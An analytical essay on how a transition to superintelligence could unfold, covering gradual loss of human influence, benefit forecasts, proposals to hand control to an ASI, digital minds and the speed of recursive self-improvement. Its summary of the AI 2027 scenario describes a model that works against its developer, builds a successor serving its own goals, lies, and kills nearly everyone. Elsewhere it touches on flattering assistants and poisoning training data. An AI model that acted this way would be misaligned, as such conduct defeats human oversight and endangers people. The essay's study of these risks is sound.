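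A legal right to take back decisions is also of little use if people can no longer manage without the AI system. Sienicki and Sienicki recommend independent fallback systems, people who keep their skills, and tested procedures for returning to human control. A parliament that wanted to keep real power over an automated tax office would therefore have to pay for staff it hardly ever used, and that spending would be easy to cut.

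### Owners and honest assistants

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that even if most people lost their influence, the owners of AI would keep theirs. If AI systems own nothing, all the income they produce goes to people. Competition does not obviously change this, since an owner can let an AI run a business unsupervised and still collect the profits. If AI systems did earn wages, cheap copying might push their pay down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax anything above that.

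The notes therefore predict power concentration. They rate the disempowerment of everyone, in a world that has solved alignment, as about a tenth as likely as extreme power concentration or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. This is a guess, but the reasoning behind it is persuasive, because it is hard to see why the few dozen people who run the leading states and companies would let themselves lose everything. For a citizen without capital, though, it makes little difference whether influence passes to machines or to 10,000 owners, and the owners could gain that influence through ordinary market competition, without a coup.

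Aligned assistants might help people keep their influence. A truthful AI could warn people where a policy was leading, and Kulveit and colleagues themselves suggest AI delegates that would represent people's interests. Such a delegate could read every bill before parliament and tell its user which ones to oppose. Because the loss of influence is gradual, people would also have time to notice problems and correct them with AI's help.

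This assumes that people would choose honest assistants and listen to them. The notes also describe a more worrying scenario, in which about 20 companies in several rival blocs develop frontier AI. Users prefer assistants that flatter them and play down distant risks, so companies supply these. People who object use AI less and found fewer companies, and their share of the economy shrinks. Wealth would matter too, since a citizen's delegate with $10 of compute might have to argue against a company's delegate with $10 million of compute.

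The scenario depends on AI systems that are aligned enough not to seize power but not enough to serve people well. According to the notes, this probably would not last, because millions of very fast AI systems would be working on alignment and might soon fix the problem. They might not fix it if their developers profited from the AI systems' flattery.

### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts of a gradual loss of influence describe how each loss leads to the next but ignore how people's reactions would slow or reverse the process. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers did the same in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 and won limits on how studios could use AI. Many of the people AI displaces will be skilled professionals, who may be better at organising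 than earlier groups.

Jedlička uses "social singularity" to mean a sudden change in society caused by the expectation that very advanced AI will arrive. If enough people believed that AI was about to make them powerless, they might restrict it before that happened. Countries would also react differently. Jedlička suggests that the European Union's welfare systems and labour protections might soften the loss of jobs, while the Chinese government could control both the technology and public debate more tightly. If countries differ this much, a single worldwide loss of human influence is less likely.

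The critique is right that the outcome depends on politics, but it doesn't show that resistance would succeed. The machine-breakers delayed mechanisation only briefly. The writers won because studios still needed scripts from them, and people whose work an ASI could do would have no such power if they went on strike. Jedlička accepts that some paths still end in disempowerment and that governments may suppress a revolt and emerge stronger.

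People therefore have the best chance of resisting while employers and governments still depend on them, which is also when the danger is hardest to see. A country that restricted AI on its own might fall behind its rivals, so its voters would have to accept lower growth or persuade other countries to restrict AI too.

### How would anyone notice?

No single event would mark the loss of influence. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) propose measuring influence by which groups can settle a decision. For example, on a committee with five seats that decides by majority, if AI systems hold two seats, the three people can still decide without them, but only if all three agree. If AI systems hold three, they can decide alone and the two people cannot.

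People can lose influence even if they keep every seat on a committee. If an AI system chooses which two of 200 proposals the committee votes on, it has already made most of the decision. Moon and Boudreaux therefore want organisations to track who chooses the options as well as who votes, and to test whether they could restore human decision-making.

| What to watch | People are losing influence if | People are keeping influence if |
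|---|---|---|
| Income | Wages shrink and few people own capital | Ownership or transfers spread as wages shrink |
| Public money | Governments rely on AI companies for revenue and spend less on citizens | Spending on citizens keeps up with revenue |
| Decisions | Nobody can overrule AI systems without serious disruption | Organisations overrule them and can manage without them |
| Culture | AI systems write and select most of what people read | People can easily find and choose other sources |

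Figures exist mainly for wages. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* reports the lowest labour share on record. Phillips's *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026) shows the share for businesses outside farming falling from 66.2 per cent at the end of 1960 to 53.7 per cent in early 2026. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) uses a different measure, from the Commerce Department, of pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income. It reports that 2026 may become the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half.

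AI probably explains little of this decline so far. Barr, a Federal Reserve official, says the decline began in 2001, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). International Business Times' *American Workers Are Getting The Smallest Share Of Economic Output* (2026) reports that economists disagree about how much of it comes from automation, weaker bargaining power or changes in how businesses record their income. Even the recent gains in productivity predate AI, according to the economist Gregory Daco, cited in Roytburg's *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low* (2026). Labour's share is also still about half, whereas in Restrepo's model it approaches zero.

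There is less political evidence. Unions are bargaining over AI, and Jedlička also mentions hunger strikes and attempts to sabotage models by corrupting their training data. These protests are too small to stop AI from spreading, but they show that people are not passive. As Moon and Boudreaux note, there is no widely accepted measure of how far AI has eroded human decision-making, so a government could become less responsive to its citizens for years before anyone could show that AI was the reason.

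## How good could the outcome be?

AI systems able to replace human workers could also cure diseases, reduce poverty and speed up science. The most detailed forecast of these benefits is *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. He imagines millions of copies of an AI more capable than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. A million copies working at ten times human speed would do ten million person-years of work a year, 50 times what the ASI threshold described earlier requires. If the copies coordinated well, they would probably amount to a collective ASI.

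The essay describes what could happen if everything goes right. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) repeated that this picture assumes people have dealt with the risks. He calls his forecasts guesses, and he has an interest in the benefits looking large because he runs a company that sells AI.

### Disease and ageing

Amodei expects AI to produce the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine in 5 to 10 years. He estimates that more than half of all progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or changing living things. He thinks AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool. An AI that could connect everything biologists have published might have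 seen this use sooner.

Better thinking would not have removed the whole delay, because researchers first needed experiments to find out what CRISPR did in bacteria. Cells grow at their own speed, which is one reason Amodei doubts that AI could produce a century of progress in a year.

New drugs also must pass trials in people, and Amodei argues that the trials take so long largely because most drugs barely work. Suppose half of all patients survive a disease without treatment. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect of a drug that raises survival to 55 per cent, researchers need about 1,560 patients in each group. If the drug raises survival to 90 per cent, they need about 17. The mRNA vaccines against Covid worked very well, and regulators approved them in nine months. But small trials miss rare side effects. For a 95 per cent chance of seeing a reaction that affects one person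 in 10,000, researchers must treat about 30,000 people, however well the drug works.

AI has already helped with the early steps of drug discovery, beyond AlphaFold's predictions of protein shapes. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose both the biological target and the molecule for rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs. In a trial of 71 patients published in 2025, lung capacity rose by about 98 millilitres over 12 weeks in patients given one of the doses, and fell by about 20 millilitres in those given a placebo. Each group had fewer than 20 patients, so the effect could be much smaller in a larger trial.

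Amodei forecasts that AI could help prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious diseases, prevent Alzheimer's, cure most mental illness and cut cancer deaths by 95 per cent or more. To support the cancer forecast, he cites a fall in death rates of about 2 per cent a year. A century at that rate would cut them by 87 per cent, and a 95 per cent cut would take almost 150 years, so AI would have to deliver more than a century of ordinary progress.

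His most radical medical forecast is that people could live to 150. Life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century, from about 40 to 75, and he suggests it could double again. But as he acknowledges, much of that gain came from preventing childhood deaths, which does not slow ageing. Trials would also take decades without a reliable biological measure of ageing, because a 75-year-old would need another 75 years to reach 150.

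### Poverty, energy and science

Amodei is less confident about reducing poverty, because economic growth depends on governments, and corruption can make a good plan fail. He puts annual output per person at about $2,000 in sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States. In what he calls a dream scenario, poor countries grow by 20 per cent a year, half from better economic decisions and half from new technology. If output per person grew that fast, sub-Saharan Africa would reach about $12,400 in ten years, roughly China's level today, and the present American level in 20 years.

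The most successful East Asian economies grew by about 10 per cent a year in the late twentieth century. At that rate, closing the same gap would take 38 years. They grew by exporting goods that low-paid factory workers made. A country that has not yet industrialised may lose this opportunity once machines can do the work more cheaply, so AI could make poor countries healthier while making it harder for people there to earn a living.

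Abundance would also require much more energy. If eight billion people each used energy at the American rate of roughly 9 kilowatts, world consumption would rise from about 20 to more than 70 terawatts. Sunlight could supply this many times over. An ASI could design cheaper solar panels and batteries on a computer, but people or robots would still have to mine the metals, build the factories and put up power lines, often across land whose owners object.

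Scientific fields vary widely in how much equipment they need. A mathematical proof requires only thought and computers, whereas particle physicists already have many theories and lack the data to choose between them. An ASI would probably also need a larger particle accelerator to get that data, though it might help people build one faster.

| Benefit | What more thinking could supply | What else it would need |
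|---|---|---|
| Cures for diseases | Drug designs and new research tools | Experiments, trials and factories |
| Longer lives | Theories of ageing and possible treatments | Decades of trials, or a reliable early measure of ageing |
| Less poverty | Economic plans and cheaper products | Roads, power stations and governments willing to act |
| Clean energy | Better panels, batteries and reactors | Mines, construction and permits |
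| Scientific knowledge | Proofs, theories and simulations | New instruments where data are missing |
| Peace | Draft treaties and methods of inspection | Rivals willing to sign and admit inspectors |

### Peace and better decisions

Amodei sees no strong reason to expect AI to favour peace or democracy. AI can help both sides in a conflict, and it makes propaganda and surveillance more effective. He therefore wants democracies to gain a lead in AI, use it to achieve military superiority, and share the benefits with countries that support them. But a rival that expected to fall behind permanently might attack first, unless it trusted the democracies' offer to share the benefits.

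AI could improve decisions within countries more easily than decisions between them. It could tell people which public services they are entitled to and help them apply. Courts could use it as an adviser and test it for bias by giving it the same case many times, changing only the defendant's name. Nobody can test a human judge this way, because the judge would remember the case.

Better advice would not end political disagreement, because people differ about goals as well as facts. An ASI might predict exactly what a carbon tax would do, but voters would still have to decide how much to give up for later generations.

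### Equal technology, different rights

Discovering cures requires little sharing of power, because a dictator's laboratory could do it as well as a university could, and the dictator might want the cures just as much. Access to the benefits requires the ASI's owners to share what it produces, which even a single government could do. Amodei thinks about half of AI's health benefits could reach the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years, but only with a huge political and charitable effort. Freedom requires more sharing of power, because people must control the ASI and no small group of them can be free to use it against the rest.

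Suppose two countries have the same ASI, the same income per person and a monthly injection that stops ageing. In one country, a ruling family owns the ASI and gives everybody an income and the injection. In the other, citizens own it through a public fund, voters can replace the managers, and courts enforce a right to treatment. Health and income statistics would look the same in both.

If a journalist accused the people in charge of corruption, the ruling family could cancel her next injection, while the fund's managers would have to defend such a decision in court. Whoever owns a benefit that people depend on has power over them, and few things would give more power than an injection that keeps them alive. The citizen-owned country would be freer, but it would make decisions more slowly and sometimes have worse managers.

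### Rule by a benevolent superintelligence

In a third possible arrangement, an ASI would rule alone and treat people well. Supporters of "handover" would deliberately give it this power. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes the writer Scott Alexander, who would let a godlike AI choose its own direction and humanity's, provided people were satisfied that it was fully aligned. He suggests telling it to "please arrange the world as you see fit".

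An ASI that cared about everyone could prevent wars, listen to every citizen and rule without growing old or favouring its relatives. Supporters of handing control to such an ASI can fairly ask what the realistic alternatives are. These might include a human dictator, an arms race or a slow loss of influence to AI systems that care about people less. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, dislikes handover but says that, apart from not building superintelligence, every alternative he knows of is either worse or too unstable to last.

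Teslo objects that it is unclear how anyone could establish that the AI was benevolent, what democracy would mean under its rule, or when most of humanity would consent to it. The first objection alone makes handing over control reckless today, because people cannot yet verify an AI system's goals.

The other objections would remain even if people could. A ruler that cared about people would presumably care about their wish to govern themselves, and might leave them most decisions or refuse to rule. Even then, people would govern themselves only with its permission. Philosophers in the republican tradition hold that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time. Supporters can reply that a perfectly aligned ASI would never turn cruel. But people still could not overrule it if they came to want something it thought was bad for them.

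A vote would not fully solve the problem of consent. Ordinary elections bind the losers only until the next election, but if 60 per cent of people voted for handover, the other 40 per cent and everyone born later would have to live with a decision they could never reverse.

Support for handover is hard to measure. Teslo estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community supports it, according to Williams's *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (2026). Amodei denies that he or Anthropic supports it, but Williams doubts him. OpenAI's Dean Ball says that much of the AI industry expects machines to take over the direction of society because it seems inevitable, not because it seems good (The Harvard Crimson, 2026, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*).

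OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* instead proposes limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Such limits would work only if rival developers kept to them too. Another compromise would be to hand a superintelligence one task at a time, such as preventing pandemics, with each handover ending after ten years unless voters renewed it. People would have to remain able to do the task themselves, and the superintelligence would have to give up the power when asked. Handing over power is easier to defend if the only alternative is catastrophe than while people can still limit or delay superintelligence.

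### Would people still have a purpose?

People could be rich, healthy and free and still find that nobody needed them. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom considers a "solved world", in which human effort has no practical use and people can reshape human nature. He calls this a post-instrumental condition. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* contrasts this world with the "shallow" utopias of earlier writers, which still have scarcity and illness but handle them better.

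The problem goes further than losing jobs. Someone who no longer had to work could still exercise to stay fit, or study to learn French. In a solved world, tiny machines could keep them fit while they slept, and a change to their brain could let them speak French without studying.

Amodei replies that most people are not the best in the world at anything and don't mind. He enjoys video games and cycling up mountains although others do both better, and he thinks meaning comes mostly from relationships. Millions of people still play chess long after computers overtook the best humans, which supports his view.

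His reply is less convincing when the point of an activity is to achieve something new or to help someone. In *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, Zhou (2026) describes a friend who asked Claude to improve a tool-assisted speedrun of the game *Pokémon Blue*, a computer-aided attempt to finish it as fast as possible. The friend had never run the game but had a new world record after a couple of days. Someone who had spent years looking for that record could still enjoy playing, but could no longer hope to find it first. A nurse who took the job to help the sick might likewise get little from practising on healthy volunteers.

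Some purposes would survive because they require a particular person. A machine might cook a better birthday dinner, but it could not replace the one a daughter cooked for her father. Traditions, promises and contests between people could provide similar purposes. An ASI could also offer to change people's brains so that they no longer missed being needed. This would solve the problem if wellbeing consists only of feeling good, but if it also includes achievement, people would still have lost something without noticing it.

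### Could a wonderful world still fall short?

Unnoticed losses are central to MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, who argues that humanity could avoid catastrophe and still miss most of what is possible. He multiplies the chance S that humanity survives by the value F of the future if it does, where the best feasible future counts as 1 and extinction as 0. His illustration sets S at 0.8 and F at 0.1, which gives a value of 0.08:

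Gain from removing every risk to survival: (1 − S) · F = 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02

Gain from making the surviving future as good as possible: S · (1 − F) = 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72

On these numbers, improving the future has 36 times as much potential as protecting it. But nobody knows how easy either would be, so improving it isn't necessarily 36 times as urgent. MacAskill considers this uncertainty the best argument against giving priority to improving the future.

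The low figure for F needs defending, because the surviving world might be very pleasant. In one of the essays, MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse describe a "common-sense utopia" of 100 billion happy people who are free to live as they like, with no war and hardly any animal suffering. They argue that even this world could contain a moral disaster its inhabitants did not notice. Many people in past societies accepted slavery as normal, and today people keep tens of billions of farm animals in miserable conditions.

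A utopia could also rest on a mistaken view of what makes life good. Suppose it filled distant planets with minds that felt constant bliss but had no friends, knowledge or freedom. This would be an excellent outcome if only feelings matter, but an enormous waste if those other things matter too.

MacAskill and Moorhouse treat the value of the future as a product of several factors, each between 0 and 1, to show how much value one mistake could destroy. If four factors are perfect and a fifth is 0.1, their average is 0.82 but their product is only 0.1. If five factors are independent and each is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, the expected value of the future is (1/2)⁵, or about 3 per cent of the maximum.

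The result depends heavily on the assumption that the five factors are independent. A society wise enough to get one thing right might also get the others right. If the factors always rose and fell together, the expected value would be 1/6, or about 17 per cent. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* raises another objection, that the model leaves out futures worse than nothing. Allowing negative factors would not by itself fix this, because two negative factors have a positive product.

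The most contested assumption is that a bigger future is a better one. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so if value rises in proportion to the resources people use well, a perfect society that filled just the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of what is possible. The same view implies that a gamble with a 0.001 per cent chance of a near-best future, and extinction otherwise, is over 100,000 times as good as a guaranteed common-sense utopia around one star. MacAskill and Moorhouse recognise that this seems fanatical, and do not say that anyone should take the gamble.

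They therefore consider views that limit how much good the future can contain. On one such view, which totals the good and the bad separately, extra good soon adds almost nothing to the future's value. A civilisation around all 10²² reachable stars would then fail to be even mostly great if it put the resources of a single star to bad use. They find some more forgiving views implausible for other reasons.

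A reader can reject this reasoning by denying that it is a loss when happy people never come to exist. On that view, a common-sense utopia might be close to the best possible world. But the argument about unnoticed mistakes would still apply, because people in a small world can also be wrong about what makes life good or who deserves protection.

MacAskill recommends aiming for what he calls viatopia, rather than for a detailed ideal. Viatopia is a condition in which the risk of catastrophe is very low, many moral views can flourish and major decisions remain open. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that people could not simply build an aligned ASI and leave the rest to it, because some problems will arise, and some opportunities will close, before one exists. For example, countries might already have claimed resources in space by then.

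### Would digital minds count?

Nobody knows whether a computer program could be conscious. If it could, an abundant world might contain far more conscious programs than people. Suppose ten billion people live in comfort while a trillion digital workers run the economy. If there is even a 1 per cent chance that the workers are conscious, the expected number of conscious workers is ten billion, equal to the human population. Their suffering could make the world terrible even if every human were content, and their enjoyment might account for most of the good in it.

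MacAskill and Moorhouse describe the risks of giving digital minds too few rights or too many. People might treat conscious programs as property and delete them after they finished a task. Owning them might be wrong even if they liked their work. But giving them full political rights could soon leave humans powerless. If ten million digital citizens doubled in number every year, they would outnumber eight billion people within ten years and could win every election. A society could avoid this by protecting digital minds from suffering and deletion without giving each new copy a vote, though it would then have a permanent class of beings with no political say.

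It would be hard to tell which mistake people were making. A developer can train a program to say that it is conscious or that it isn't, so its statements are weak evidence. Owners would profit from believing that their AI workers felt nothing, and might train AI advisers to agree with them.

If digital minds matter morally, an AI takeover that killed everyone would still be a monstrous crime, but the world it left behind would not necessarily be worthless. Teslo reports overhearing people in San Francisco say that human extinction would be acceptable if something better took our place. Caring about digital minds does not imply that view, since people could create good digital lives without giving up their own.

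Controlling AI systems could also harm them, because it may involve constant monitoring, retraining and deletion. People would still have good reason to use these measures on a system whose goals they could not verify. They also have reason to study whether such systems can suffer before building a trillion of them, because a society that depended on the systems' work would be reluctant to investigate.

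## How does the speed of the transition change the outcome?

A society needs time to test an ASI's goals, rewrite tax laws, or study digital minds before building a trillion of them. How much time it gets depends largely on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their successors, which then make faster or larger improvements to the next ones.

AI can contribute to its own improvement to varying degrees, as Amodei describes in a passage quoted in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026). AI companies have for years used models to filter training data and make their chips' calculations more efficient, which Amodei considers unremarkable. At the other extreme, models would build their own successors, and those would build theirs, without any human involvement or understanding. Amodei thinks AI cannot do this yet but may be able to soon.

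### The feedback model

The equation behind the century-in-a-decade estimate also works for AI software:

g = α · S^λ · A^(−β)

Here A is the level of the software, measured by how much work it gets out of a given set of computers, and g is its growth rate. If AI systems do all the research and the hardware stays fixed, research effort S grows only because the software improves, so S is proportional to A. The equation then becomes

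g = α · A^(λ−β)

Davidson and his co-authors use a model of this kind to examine whether better software alone could cause an intelligence explosion, meaning rapidly accelerating progress in AI. In the model, growth speeds up if λ, the return to research effort, is larger than β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find. Otherwise growth slows down, even though AI does all the research.

If λ − β is 0.2, each doubling of the software multiplies its growth rate by 2^0.2, or about 1.15, so the next doubling takes about 13 per cent less time. If λ − β is −0.2, each doubling takes about 15 per cent longer than the one before.

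| λ − β | First doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 6 months | 3.4 months | 1.7 months | 2.9 years |
| 0 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| −0.2 | 6 months | 10.4 months | 20.9 months | 10.1 years |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as good. In the accelerating case, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many of them would fit into less than four years. This is impossible, so something the equation leaves out has to stop the growth. Genewein and colleagues expect frictions to slow the growth into an S-shaped curve, but say that nobody knows when they would start to matter.

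Acceleration is also different from speed. If its first doubling took only one month, the slowing case would complete ten doublings in about 20 months, well before an accelerating case whose first doubling took six months. A transition could therefore be too fast for governments to follow without becoming an explosion.

*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) describes a common way to estimate which case applies. Researchers divide the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort, and call the result r. In the equation above, r equals λ/β, so growth speeds up if r is greater than 1. For technology as a whole, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* sets λ at 0.75 and β at 2.4, which makes r about 0.3. An explosion is therefore possible only if returns to research are much higher in AI software than in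 technology generally.

Genewein and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency has grown about threefold a year over the last decade. The number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort, r, would be 1.6 if effort doubled every year over that period, but 0.8 if it quadrupled. Effort includes both researchers and the chips they use for experiments, and people can reasonably disagree about how to combine the two.

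Efficiency is also difficult to measure, because some algorithms help large models much more than small ones. Davidson gives an example with invented numbers, in which a company trains one model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. The 2025 algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the newer model, so the new algorithms seem about 3.3 times as efficient. At the smaller 2025 scale, however, they might be only 2.5 times as efficient. The smaller figure is the relevant one for a software explosion, because the hardware would hardly grow. Using it would reduce an estimated r of 1.2 to about 0.9.

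Davidson thinks the real correction is small, because companies probably measure their progress every few months, and training runs do not grow much in that time. But if r is close to 1, even a small correction could determine whether growth speeds up or slows down.

### Limits from computers and experiments

AI researchers test their ideas by training models, which takes chips. If a company had ten times as many AI researchers and the same hardware, each would have a tenth as many chips to use. The researchers could choose their experiments more carefully or run smaller ones. But small experiments would sometimes mislead them, because an idea that barely helps a small model may help a large one a great deal. The same problem complicates Davidson's estimate.

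Training also takes time. According to a forum comment in *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), the largest runs take three to four months. If every improvement had to wait for a new three-month run, there could be at most four generations of AI a year, however fast the researchers thought. Developers can reduce this wait by improving a model after its main training or by using better algorithms to shorten the run.

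The hardware would probably not stay fixed for long. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which counts both hardware and software efficiency, grows about tenfold a year. Cheaper chips contribute a factor of 1.5, higher spending a factor of 2.5 and better algorithms a factor of 3. If the supply of chips stopped growing, algorithms would have to improve about twice as fast to maintain this trend. Automated research could then double the pace of algorithmic progress without visibly accelerating the growth of effective compute.

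It is also unclear how much more capable an AI becomes when its effective compute doubles. Genewein and colleagues consider it possible that each further step in ability takes several times as much compute as the last. In that case even explosive growth in A would produce steady progress in what AI can do.

### Signs of acceleration in 2026

The most discussed recent evidence concerns pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict the next piece of text, called a token. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. It is the average of −ln p over all the tokens in that text, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token, so a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero.

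On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's figures for this measure, which he also calls log-perplexity, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If the figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the three models typically gave the correct token a probability of about 37, 40 and 47 per cent. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70, or a probability of about 50 per cent.

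In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the pretraining losses of OpenAI's models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. A year of progress at the later rate would have taken about seven years at the earlier rate.

A model's pretraining loss and its ability can improve at different speeds. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to solve problems and write code. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 respectively on a broader scale of capability. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares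 Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss barely changed in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the models became far more useful.

Broader measures give different dates for the acceleration. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts it in April 2024, when growth in the best score on its index of many benchmarks nearly doubled. This roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two such indexes have not departed from their trends the way OpenAI's loss has. METR suggests that this is because models differ in how well they use long outputs, which loss does not measure.

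The recent fall in loss could have causes other than AI improving AI. The forum writer gw argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once. Mowshowitz reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the curve's shape comes from how OpenAI measured the loss. OpenAI used a small set of text from its own code, and its newer models split text into tokens differently from GPT-4. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the break in the curve.

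If gw's explanation is right, the decline will soon slow as the backlog of old ideas runs out, whereas self-improvement would make it continue. Other companies' figures would also help, because OpenAI's earlier difficulties cannot explain a similar break elsewhere. Kaplan published Anthropic's curve in December, but the curves are hard to compare because companies use different data and split text differently.

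The companies have more direct evidence, but outsiders can see little of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI speeds up the company's research, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Amodei (2026), who is well placed to know, says in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI helps to build the next generation. The published figures support his claim of acceleration, but they do not show how much of it AI caused and are not enough to calculate r.

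### How speed affects control, power and adaptation

The faster AI improves, the more capable flawed systems can become before anyone finds the flaw. A flaw in a system's goals might take six months to detect. If capability doubles every two years, the newest systems will be about 19 per cent more capable by then. If it doubles every month, they will be 64 times as capable, and several generations may have inherited the flaw. Supervisors who were already falling behind would also have less time to develop better methods.

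*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* imagines the twentieth century happening ten times faster to show how having less time affects human decisions. The bombing of Hiroshima comes three months after the Manhattan Project starts. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have made a quite different and much riskier choice.

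A faster transition is dangerous because some things, such as human thought, don't speed up with it. If everything sped up equally, events would only happen sooner. The same paper compares the mismatch to a century in which technology advances normally but everyone is awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. AI advisers could prepare better options for a president, but a president who wanted to understand them would still need time to read them.

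Speed also changes how much a lead matters. Suppose two companies have the same hardware and follow the same path in the table above, but one is six months behind. When the leader finishes its first doubling, its software is twice as good as its rival's. When it finishes its tenth, its software is eight times as good in the accelerating case and about 1.2 times as good in the slowing case. A rapid transition therefore makes a short lead more likely to end in one group's dominance, unless the rival steals or copies the leader's methods.

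Workers can adapt to a slow change much more easily than to a fast one. If people work for 40 years, about 2.5 per cent of an occupation retires each year. Employers could therefore cut an occupation by half over 20 years without dismissing anyone, by not replacing those who retire. If they cut it by half in two years, retirement would cover only 5 per cent, and the other 45 per cent would lose their jobs. In Korinek and Suh's fastest AGI scenario, wages collapse after about three years, less than one US presidential term, so voters might have no chance to choose a different policy first.

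A slower transition is not always safer. It gives rivals time to catch up, which could lead to an arms race instead of a single dominant power. It also makes people's gradual loss of influence harder to notice, because each year looks much like the one before. Extra time helps most when people can see a problem and still have the power to fix it.

### The two endings of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Eli Lifland and colleagues, follows one fictional company through such a transition. By late 2027, AI systems do most of the company's research, and the company finds evidence that its best model is working against it. It is only a few months ahead of China. The scenario then splits into two endings.

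In the race ending, the people in charge decide that stopping is too risky. The suspect model designs its successor to serve its own goals, and the successor makes itself indispensable to the government and the economy. The American and Chinese systems then agree on a peace that benefits the systems rather than their owners. Once robots can run the economy, the AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

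In the slowdown ending, the company restricts the model, brings in outside researchers and catches the model lying. The company then returns to older, more transparent designs and builds safer systems from them. The United States still reaches superintelligence first and makes a deal with China. People survive and become very rich, but a small committee controls the most powerful AI, so the danger of concentrated power remains.

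The endings illustrate how a few months could matter, but they are fictional, and the second depends on the generous assumption that the researchers fix alignment within months, before China overtakes them. Lifland now writes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that a year or two is unlikely to be enough. If he is right, a company that made the cautious choice in the scenario could still lose control of the next system it built.

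### What does a year of delay cost?

About 60 million people die each year, out of a population of some eight billion. If ASI would prevent all of those deaths, delaying it by a year would cost 60 million lives. The delay could also save lives by making extinction less likely. The two effects are equal when

reduction in extinction risk × 8 billion = 60 million

which gives a reduction of 0.0075, or 0.75 percentage points. On this calculation, a year that lowered the risk from 10 to 9 per cent would be worth its cost, while one that lowered it from 10 to 9.5 per cent would not.

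The assumption that ASI would prevent every death is much too strong. Accidents, wars and murders would not all stop, and some people would have no access to treatment or would refuse it. If ASI prevented half of all deaths, the break-even point would fall to about 0.38 points. Existing AI would also continue to help medicine during a delay, so the delay would lose only the extra benefit of more advanced systems.

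If ASI arrived later, slow clinical trials would mostly spread the resulting deaths over more years rather than reduce their total. Suppose ASI prevented 3 million deaths in its first year, 6 million in its second and so on, until it prevented all 60 million annual deaths in its twentieth. If it arrived a year later, 3 million more people would die in each of those 20 years. That adds up to 60 million deaths, the same as if ASI could prevent all deaths from its first year.

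A one-year delay may be worthwhile even when a ten-year delay is not. If the risk of extinction starts at 20 per cent and safety research halves it every five years, the first year of delay removes about 2.6 percentage points, far more than the 0.75 needed to justify it. The gain shrinks as the risk falls. After about nine years, the risk is just under 6 per cent and another year's delay is no longer worthwhile. If research did not reduce the risk at all, even the first year of delay would not be worthwhile.

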